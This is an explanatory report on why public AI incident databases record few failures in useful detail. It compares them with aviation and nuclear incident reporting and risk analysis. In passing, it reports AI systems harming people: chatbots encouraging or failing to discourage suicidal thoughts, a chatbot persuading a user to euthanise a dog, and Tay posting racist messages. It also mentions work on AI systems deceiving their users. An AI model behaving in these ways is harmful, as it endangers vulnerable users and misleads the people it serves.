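# Why AI incident databases are thin, and what nuclear and aviation incident reporting can teach AI risk analysis

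## What makes a record of past failures useful for judging risk?

An incident database contains records of failures and near misses in one industry or with one technology. Civil aviation and nuclear power have kept such databases for decades. Engineers search them for faults that might recur, and risk analysts use them to estimate the chance of events too rare to count directly. Artificial intelligence has several public databases too, but most of their entries come from news coverage, and few explain how the failure happened.

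### Five words and a cockpit fire

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, takes the terms "incident" and "accident" from aviation and explains them with the example of a cockpit fire. A small fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but a fire that burns crew members while they are putting it out is an accident.

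A very similar event happened on 16 May 2010, when fire broke out beside the captain's windshield on United Airlines flight 27, a Boeing 757 flying from New York to Los Angeles with 112 people on board. The captain put it out, the crew diverted to Washington Dulles, and nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, described the event in a *Safety Recommendation* (2011) and in a final report that the Aviation Safety Network reproduces.

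A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. On United 27 it was an electrical terminal in the windshield's heating circuit, held by a screw with no lock washer. Mechanics had fitted that windshield in January 2007, so the hazard had probably been present for more than three years before the fire. The fire was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An accident is an event that did cause serious harm. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) counts any second-degree burn as a serious injury, so one such burn on the captain's hand would have made United 27 an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the worldwide rules, notes in Annex 13 that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result", so a near miss is as useful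 as an accident for studying causes.

In aviation, "incident" excludes accidents, but writers on AI often use the word for both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), for example, defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have. From here on, this report uses the wider sense, except where a law or a database defines the word differently.

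A precursor is an event that is part of a known path to disaster and would have led there if further safeguards had failed. A near miss counts as a precursor only once someone has worked out the rest of that path. The NTSB described the path for cockpit fires in an earlier *Safety Recommendation* (2007), three years before United 27. Smoke or fire can damage other systems or distract, blind or incapacitate the crew, which could lead to an accident.

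### What a well-specified precedent contains

A well-specified precedent is a past failure recorded in enough detail to use in a risk model. The record needs six items: the system and its version, the sequence of events, the causes, the safeguards that worked or failed, the consequences, and the exposure. The United 27 record has the first five, but an analyst has to find the exposure elsewhere.

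**System and version.** The investigators identified the individual aircraft (built in 1990, 67,253 hours flown), the windshield and the terminal on it. This detail lets an analyst find every other machine with the same weakness. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was already drafting a rule on these terminals after earlier fires, and the final version, FAA (2010), applied to 1,212 American airliners. The agency could also compare manufacturers, which would have been impossible if the records had listed only the aircraft maker and the type of failure. Among windshields with screw connections, PPG's failed about twice as often as GKN's, so the FAA ordered airlines to reinspect the PPG ones every 6,000 flight hours or two years, whichever came later, and doubled both limits for the GKN ones.

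**Sequence of events.** When a record gives the steps in order, an analyst can see each point at which the outcome could have changed. Crews had noticed electrical smells on two of the three flights before the fire, and the captain of the last one reported that a connector looked burnt and was hot to the touch. A mechanic mistook the terminal for a different part and put off the repair. On the next flight, the terminal ignited just after the plane levelled off at 36,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks and goggles, as their checklist required. The captain then left his seat to get the extinguisher from the back wall, reached the end of his oxygen hose, and lost his mask and goggles. He emptied the extinguisher, and the fire went out but came back within seconds. He lost the mask again while fetching a second extinguisher, which put the fire out. At about 500 feet above the ground, the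 inner pane of his windshield cracked so badly that he could not see out, and the first officer landed the plane. The NTSB's main recommendation was for longer oxygen hoses, and it came from the captain losing his mask, a detail that a summary could easily have left out.

**Causes.** The missing washer left the connection loose, which raised the electrical resistance and overheated the terminal. The maintenance manuals did not tell mechanics to fit the washer, and United's manual, unlike Boeing's, allowed the 50-hour delay. Causes show where else to look and which repairs might work, but they are also the item most open to dispute. Investigators had traced fires at the same terminal in 2004 to a screw that had gone in crooked. Several airlines told the FAA that nobody had yet found the root cause, and asked it to withdraw its rule until someone did. The FAA refused, saying that inspections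 would catch a failing terminal whatever the cause. It had found that most of the electrical arcing occurred within 500 flight hours of work on the window, which points to assembly errors. But United 27's windshield had been in place for over three years, so the pattern did not cover every case.

A useful record lists which safeguards failed and which worked, so that an analyst can judge how close the event came to something worse. In the cockpit fire on United 27, the maintenance check failed, the oxygen hose was too short, and the first extinguisher held the fire for only seconds. The second extinguisher worked, and so did the simplest safeguard, a second pilot behind a second windshield. Two cockpit fires may both end with no injuries, but a fire that goes out at the first attempt is a much milder warning than one that takes two extinguishers and blocks the captain's view of the runway.

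The **consequences** in this case were minor damage, a diversion and no injuries. A regulator needs this information to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. The FAA estimated that cost at one hour of work, or $85, per aircraft for each round of inspections.

**Exposure.** This is the amount of activity in which the failure could have occurred, such as flights, reactor-years or tasks given to an AI agent. Boeing told the NTSB that it had received 35 reports of smoke or flame at these terminals on four aircraft models between January 2001 and May 2010. Whether 35 is a lot depends on how much those aircraft flew. It also depends on the reporting rate, the share of events that actually reach a record. With *n* recorded events, exposure *T* and reporting rate *r*, the estimated failure rate is

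*n* / (*r* × *T*)

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, so 91 recorded collisions represent about 100 real ones. If the share of failures reported, *r*, is unknown, dividing the number of recorded failures, *n*, by the amount of use, *T*, gives only a minimum failure rate. If *T* is also unknown, a rising count could mean more frequent failures, more use or more diligent reporting, and we can't tell which from the record. McGregor's figure for progress in air safety, an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, is informative because it measures deaths per passenger mile.

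### Risk as three questions

The standard definition of risk in the nuclear industry comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. One full answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

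R = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, N

Each *s* is a risk scenario, a step-by-step causal path from a hazard to a harm. A good record helps an analyst write the scenario down by describing the system, the sequence of events, the causes and the safeguards. Exposure and how often the safeguards held help the analyst estimate *p*, and the recorded consequences help estimate *x*.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability *times* consequence. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to the certain death of one person, though hardly anyone would treat those as the same problem. They also distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard.

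No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early attempt to calculate the danger from US nuclear plants, had raised this objection because they worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but didn't see this as an argument against reactors, since the analysis of any alternative would be incomplete in the same way. They proposed adding a category for everything else and estimating its probability like any other, starting from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That fact is stronger evidence after decades of operation than after a year or two. Records also help because analysts can use an unfamiliar near miss to move a scenario out of "everything else" and onto the list.

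They also distinguished frequency, which comes from counting repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. This matters when data are scarce, because an analyst can state a probability with very little data, as long as the estimate is suitably uncertain. In Kaplan (1997), *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the estimate starts as a broad curve and narrows as evidence comes in.

### Breaking a disaster into parts

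Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a disaster by splitting it into smaller events and combining their probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts pick an outcome to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core. They list the events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which further failures would also be needed, calculate the likelihood of each combination, and add up the results. The method suits rare disasters because parts fail far more often than whole systems. Few reactors have melted down, but there are many records of pumps and valves breaking.

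An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works or fails. For the cockpit fire, the tree starts with the terminal igniting. The first branch is whether the crew puts the fire out. If they don't, the next is whether at least one pilot can still see to land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terminal ignites once in a million flights, the crew fails to put the fire out one time in ten, and neither pilot can see to land in one in twenty of those failures. The worst path then has a probability of 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200 million flights.

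A fault tree starts from one failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, the ignition needs a loose connection *and* an inspection that misses it. The connection can be loose because the washer is missing *or* because the screw went in crooked. At each "and", the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the causes are independent. At each "or", adding the probabilities is close enough if they are small. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, each safeguard in the event tree has its own fault tree, which gives the chance that the safeguard fails.

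Risk calculations most easily go wrong when they assume that failures are independent. After United 27 landed, investigators found no lock washer on any of the terminals of either pilot's windshield. An analyst who treated the two windshields as independent safeguards would square the probability of losing one and get a far too small probability of losing both, because a single omission in a manual had weakened both. Investigators could discover this shared weakness only by examining the parts that had not burned.

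The same diagrams can in principle be used for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch an event tree that begins with the release of a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. Its later branches depend on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Drawing the tree is fairly easy, but estimating the probability of each branch is hard because, as they note, historical data are lacking. One substitute they discuss is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists.

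### Learning or accountability

Someone has to supply this detail. Investigators learned from the captain of United 27 that he had lost his mask twice. How freely people talk depends a good deal on what they expect the listener to do with the information.

Some records exist for learning, so that the next failure can be prevented, and others for accountability, to establish who was responsible and impose corrections or penalties. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, write that systems serving both purposes are rare because the two require conflicting designs. Near misses and embarrassing detail are needed for learning, usually without names, whereas accountability requires names and facts that will stand up to challenge. People tend to keep quiet if a voluntary scheme sends their reports to an agency that can fine them. Making reports mandatory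 helps only partly, because a law can force a company to disclose that something happened, but it is much harder to force a frank account of why.

After a fatal TWA crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, invited reports of close calls but received none, according to General Aviation News (2012). Pilots would not admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA funds the replacement scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot take away licences.

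Confidentiality can make a reported failure harder to investigate, as the windshield fires show. In February 2006 the NTSB learned through this system of smoke and fire near the same terminal on another 757, from an unknown operator. It was useful to know that the problem had recurred, but without knowing the airline, investigators had no obvious way to obtain the windshield and take it apart, as they had done after the 2004 fires.

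Learning about a fault doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, and the NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA had said in 2004 that it would make Boeing's redesigned terminal mandatory. Three years later the NTSB was complaining that no order had appeared, partly because of disagreements over wording that Boeing and the FAA called minor. The order came in July 2010, two months after the fire on United 27, and it required inspections but left the new part optional. The pilots' union had warned the FAA about the short oxygen hoses in 2007, so both faults were on record years before the fire. A confidential reporting scheme can do little about a delay like that, which is a reason to want accountability as well. Wei and Heim suggest building a voluntary system for sharing safety information and a separate one through which members of the public can report harm and regulators can begin an audit.

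## Which AI incident databases exist, and what do they record?

Most research on AI failures draws on three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Two other projects, the AI Vulnerability Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker, work differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an "incident" as of July 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the main dispute is over near misses, which some definitions include and others leave out.

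### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) grew out of other people's lists. McGregor, who started it, mentions several people who were already collecting AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how research assistant Sam Yoon took key words from links that two of these collectors supplied, searched Google for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by technology companies, backed the project, which opened to the public in November 2020. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

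An AIID incident is an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a link, and an editor decides whether the event qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. At least one source has to support the event, but the editors do not investigate it themselves, so many titles contain the word "reportedly". The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words.

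The rule on near harm is narrower than aviation's idea of a near miss. Atherton and McGregor count an event only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard stopped it. The rule excludes trivial events, but it also excludes most cases where a safeguard worked, which an analyst would need to count for an event tree. Editors also normally exclude errors that stay within testing and invented legal citations that a lawyer catches before filing.

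Some of the excluded material goes into a second tier. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the term "issue" for a harm that has yet to happen or has gone undetected, which is close to a hazard as defined earlier. Their example was a set of at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, which the editors had held back because none described a known misidentification. The paper also introduced the "variant", a repeat of a known failure by the same system with similar causes and harms. Without variants, every misidentification at a checkpoint would need its own entry, and the editors could not keep up.

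### The other four

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, one of the collectors McGregor cites. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that harms or could have harmed someone. A failure that nobody outside the company hears about therefore doesn't count as an incident. Members of the public submit cases, mostly from the press, and editors review them, as with the AIID.

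In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object that the repository includes smog from an xAI data centre's gas turbines and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, since no AI application caused either. The objection is fair if the aim is to count AI failures, though both cases are plainly controversies. Agarwal and Nene also found that only paying members could see the repository's data on harms.

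The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses software to compile its monitor from news articles. An OECD expert group developed the monitor to provide evidence for policy and future reporting rules. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines two kinds of event. An "AI incident" leads to one of four harms: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human or other legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to one of these harms. This definition of "hazard" is broader than the one used so far, because it includes near misses as well as dangerous conditions.

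It is also wide in practice. One OECD entry lists the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons as the hazard. Each label comes with an AI-generated explanation, so readers can at least see why the software chose it. Agarwal and Nene noted that the monitor did not accept public submissions.

The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records vulnerabilities, which in computer security are weaknesses that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Agarwal and Nene describe it as a small catalogue of general failure modes and reports of specific failures, sorted under security, ethics and performance. Most of its contents are closer to hazards than to incidents.

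The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents already collected by the AIID. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the team gives AIID reports to a large language model, which labels each incident under five classification schemes. The tracker therefore inherits the AIID's definition of an incident and its gaps, and adding the two totals together would count the same events twice.

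### What the totals count

| Database | Unit | Latest size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Numbered incident, with one or more reports attached | Numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 | AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC | Incident or issue | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
| OECD monitor | Event, from one or more news articles | About 19,565 incidents and hazards, 2 December 2026 | OECD |
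| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerability | About 40, in a paper from 2025 | Agarwal and Nene |
| MIT tracker | AIID incident, relabelled | No separate collection | MIT |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the databases. The OECD's total rose by 32 in a single day, from 19,533 on 1 December 2026. The newest item that day was headed "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI" and concerned a former OpenAI researcher. An AIID editor would normally exclude a forecast like that, because nothing has happened yet.

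AIID's incident numbers also can't be used to count harmful events, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, and incidents vary enormously in size. Two Florida households that received scam messages with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs each have a separate number, while a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people has only one.

The AIID's growth is just as hard to interpret. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure for May to July was 148, but at least 15 of those concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that fake videos around the country's election prompted a search back through local coverage. The search added cases that the international press had missed, but the increase does not show that AI became more harmful in Kosovo or elsewhere.

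The number of reports per incident is no better a measure. McGregor expected it to indicate public interest. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. One prolific submitter they asked stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

### Four ways to classify an incident

Raw entries are hard to compare, so researchers have designed schemes for labelling them, two for the harm and two for how it came about.

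The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* includes a version of this framework customised for the AIID. The MIT domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

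The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme is the most technical. An annotator records what the system was for (face recognition, say), what technology it used (a transformer neural network) and what went wrong (a bias in the data). The annotator also marks each label "known" or "potential", since they are often guessing. The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

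The AIID hosts all of these, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them across the full database. The AIID deliberately allowed several schemes. McGregor describes how members of the Partnership on AI could not agree even to endorse a Google project against bias in image recognition, because some doubted that anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. The AIID therefore let each group add its own labels, which avoided an argument over one official scheme but left each group to find people to do the labelling. An analyst who filters the AIID by a label gets only the incidents that somebody had time to annotate.

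The labels also show how little some entries contain. CSET's first scheme had a field for whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. According to figures on the AI Incident Database, annotators recorded 41 cases of harm and 15 near misses, and marked another 44 "unclear/unknown".

The MIT team hopes that language models can do the labelling. In a pilot study, two people with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten AIID incidents, then agreed on final labels. The team compared eight models' labels with these, partly using a weighted kappa, a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models scored below zero. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the final labels at least as closely as the two people had agreed with each other on all five schemes. But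 the team had tuned those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result needs to be tested on new ones. The team plans a larger study, followed by a new classification of every AIID report, which would cover more of the database than any other classification.

The human scores are more worrying than the models'. Before they conferred, the two reviewers scored only 0.31 on the severity of harm, which the team suggests was partly due to incomplete reports. Severity is one of the three things an analyst needs to estimate risk, and matching human readers on it is a low standard for a model.

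### One entry against the checklist

In Incident 1825 in the AIID, a driverless bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the day its passenger trial began. This is a favourable case for the AIID because the source is a notice from the city government, and Atherton and McGregor prefer such primary documents to press coverage. The table compares the AIID's title and the city's notice, as they stood in mid-November, with the six items of a well-specified precedent.

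| Item | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Make and model of the bus (Autonomous a2z ROii) | Software version, sensors |
| Sequence of events | At 11:31 the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and struck the wall | Speed, distances, whether the software had detected the wall |
| Causes | "Unknown (currently under investigation)" | Any cause |
| Safeguards | An operator and a safety officer on board | What either of them did, or had time to do |
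| Consequences | No injuries to the six passengers or the crew; service suspended | Damage to the bus and the wall |
| Exposure | First day of the service | Runs or kilometres completed, including earlier tests |

The entry describes the sequence of events better than many others do, but it omits the most important detail, which is whether the software detected the wall. If it didn't, the same bus could hit walls elsewhere. If it did, and treated a scrape as better than a head-on collision, the problem may lie with the speed or the choice of a narrow road. The entry is equally consistent with both explanations, which call for different repairs and lead to different risk scenarios.

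The safeguards pose a similar problem. A safety officer is on board to step in when the software makes a mistake. If the officer braked and softened the impact, the safeguard partly worked. If there was no time to react, a person on board offers little protection against this kind of failure, and an analyst should give that safeguard little credit in an event tree.

It seems possible to estimate exposure for this incident, which is unusual. An analyst with the timetable could work out how many runs the bus had completed by 11:31 that morning. One collision in a handful of runs would give a very uncertain rate, but most AIID entries don't allow even that estimate because they have no starting date for the service and no timetable.

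The city has promised to announce the cause, and AIID editors can add that announcement to the entry, so it may improve, but the format will still limit what it records. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and found that neither had one for the system's version, the incident's severity or the incident's cause. The AIID now has a field for the system involved, but Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. The AIID also has no standard field for safeguards or exposure. An editor could put such details in the description, but there is little room for them in 80 words.

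### What researchers have found in the data

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of 10 March 2025. They accepted that press coverage rarely explains technical failures, so they asked who was held accountable for the harm. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and the deployer (the organisation using the system) were known, labelled the groups harmed, and read every report on the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having an official response.

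In almost 45% of incidents, one organisation had both built and deployed the system. In 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes. Editors had tagged 163 reports as official statements from those responsible, but 97% of these were something else, such as a quote that a journalist had obtained or a victim's reaction. Only five were official statements given voluntarily. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from a company whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, they did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

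This is good evidence that, in these cases, companies hardly ever used the AIID's response scheme to supply the missing detail. The evidence is weaker for Richards and colleagues' second conclusion, that having a known culprit does not bring more accountability. They base it partly on the finding that incidents with a single developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. That 33% is about 16 incidents, and it depends on tags that they had found to be mostly wrong.

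In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what caused 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. They excluded the OECD monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers practised coding together on a tenth of the sample, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement. They recorded problems with how people used the system 301 times, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. Malicious use alone accounted for 198, and hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, for 56. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the system.

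Some of this coding is guesswork, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Where a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed, they assumed someone was. In one case a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. Their categories are also too broad to show how a system failed. They found 13 failures of safety guardrails, but an engineer would need to know which guardrail failed and what got past it.

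In an earlier study, Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions. They used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, and found that the great majority harmed the person using the system and that most involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to harm strangers with a fake video. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different samples and labelling methods, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

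Studies like these help answer the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what can happen. An analyst listing scenarios for a new voice generator would find plenty of real frauds to start from, and some idea of who the victims were. The studies don't answer the second question, how likely it is. Malicious use appears in about 40% of the sample, but nobody knows its share of all generative AI failures, or the total number of uses from which the 499 cases came. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

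The public record occasionally supports a full analysis. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. The study used press coverage and the published reports of the official bodies that had investigated the crash. Most incidents in the AIID have no such official reports.

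## Why is the public record of AI failures thin?

The public record is missing many AI failures and lacks detail about most of those it includes. These gaps have different causes, and closing one can leave the other open. If a law made every company report every failure in a single sentence, the databases would list many more failures but still explain almost nothing. A thorough inquiry into one crash can explain that crash, but it doesn't show how many others went unreported.

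### Where events drop out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages. An event must pass through all six to be included. The last column of the table gives made-up examples of how an event might drop out.

| Stage | What has to happen | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
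| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A wrong answer looks like any other answer |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | A rejected borrower never learns that a model made the decision |
| Recording | Someone writes it down, and the record survives | The company deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The record stays in an internal bug tracker |
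| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | A built-in safeguard prevented the harm |

The losses compound across the six stages. If 70% of events survived each stage, only about 12% (0.7⁶) would reach the database. The 70% is invented, and the real shares must differ greatly between a fatal car crash and a biased credit score. But the reporting rate *r* in the earlier formula for failure rates is the product of these six shares, so it can be very low even if no single stage loses most events.

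Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure one such gap by estimating how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that rate to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. They then multiplied the result by the share of chatbot responses that were poor. From OpenAI's tests, they inferred that this share fell from about 60% in 2024 to 8% by the end of 2025.

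The estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to all conversations on the subject. A poor response also doesn't always lead to harm, so editors would rightly leave many of these conversations out of an incident database. But even if the 2025 figure were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 poor responses and only twelve entries. Nobody could use those entries to judge how often chatbots fail this way.

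### Press coverage and the lack of a duty to report

According to Mengesha and colleagues, most AIID contributors submit stories they happen to read, and 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. A failure is therefore usually recorded only if a journalist thinks it worth covering and a volunteer sees the article. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that deceive the people they work for, argues that this favours novel, emotive stories with measurable harm over technical failures in which nobody dies. Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

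Press attention also changes over time for reasons unrelated to the number of failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AIID, but that each failure attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper's suspicion that underreporting heavily dominates is a judgement the paper doesn't back with measurements. Press attention varies in aviation too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on combining national accident records, cites a finding that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while the accidents became less frequent. Aviation analysts can use official records instead, but most AI failures have no official record.

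Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted AI-specific reporting duties only in the European Union, in California and, from 2027, in New York. They seem to have overlooked China, where, according to Wei and Heim, a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The EU and US duties cover only some developers and the more serious events, and none requires publication, so companies could comply fully without adding anything to the public record.

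US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

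The 1.7% is not evidence that companies broke the law, because an incident can be too small to matter to shareholders, as one misleading image in Google Search is for Alphabet. It also doesn't measure the share of all failures that companies admit to, because the sample includes only events already in a public database, and a company may explain a failure somewhere other than in a filing. The AIID also asks for explanations itself, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of the incidents added since it began asking had a response.

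### Secrecy and lawsuits

Companies can know far more about AI failures than they publish. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's internal incident database and found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI between June 2020 and February 2024. The database has fields for each incident's description, severity, root cause and repair, along with the engineers' discussion, which together provide most of the information needed for a well-specified precedent. But the paper leaves out the actual counts because of company policy, and it gives repair times only in unspecified "time units", with an average of 1.12 for generative AI incidents and 0.65 for incidents in other services.

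These incidents should not be counted as hundreds of thousands of hidden harms, because Microsoft uses "incident" for any service fault. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half involved degraded performance and over a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including the 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Still, the database shows that a large AI provider can record causes on an enormous scale, so lack of knowledge alone does not explain why public databases contain so few causes.

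Some of the secrecy protects other people. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. Outsiders have much less information than the company does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AIID lists the cause as "distributional bias", which would not help an engineer much.

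McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident databases and share the contents. After eight years this has largely not happened, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, puts much of the blame on legal liability. Anyone who sues for damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, must establish a harm, and an incident report documents one, ideally with its cause. Because the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the report through discovery, in which each party must hand over relevant documents, the companies that understand their failures best have the strongest reason not to write them down.

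McGregor thinks the danger to companies is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. If courts treat software as a product that can be defective, companies may next be held liable for their AI systems. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports instead of incident records. McGregor calls these "incident analogues", and they serve some of the same purposes without requiring anyone to write the word "harm".

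The mechanism is plausible, but McGregor supports it with court cases rather than examples of companies that stopped keeping records. Microsoft's database counts against the strongest version of the argument, since engineers there routinely write down root causes. It fits a weaker version, in which fear of lawsuits affects which failures a company describes as harms and what it lets outsiders see. The argument also leaves out the benefits of liability. Discovery can reveal documents that would otherwise have stayed private, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to fix problems. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Aviation, where a crash can also end in court, has tried to keep liability while giving people who report mistakes some legal protection.

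McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liabilities. This could stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but its competitors would learn nothing from them.

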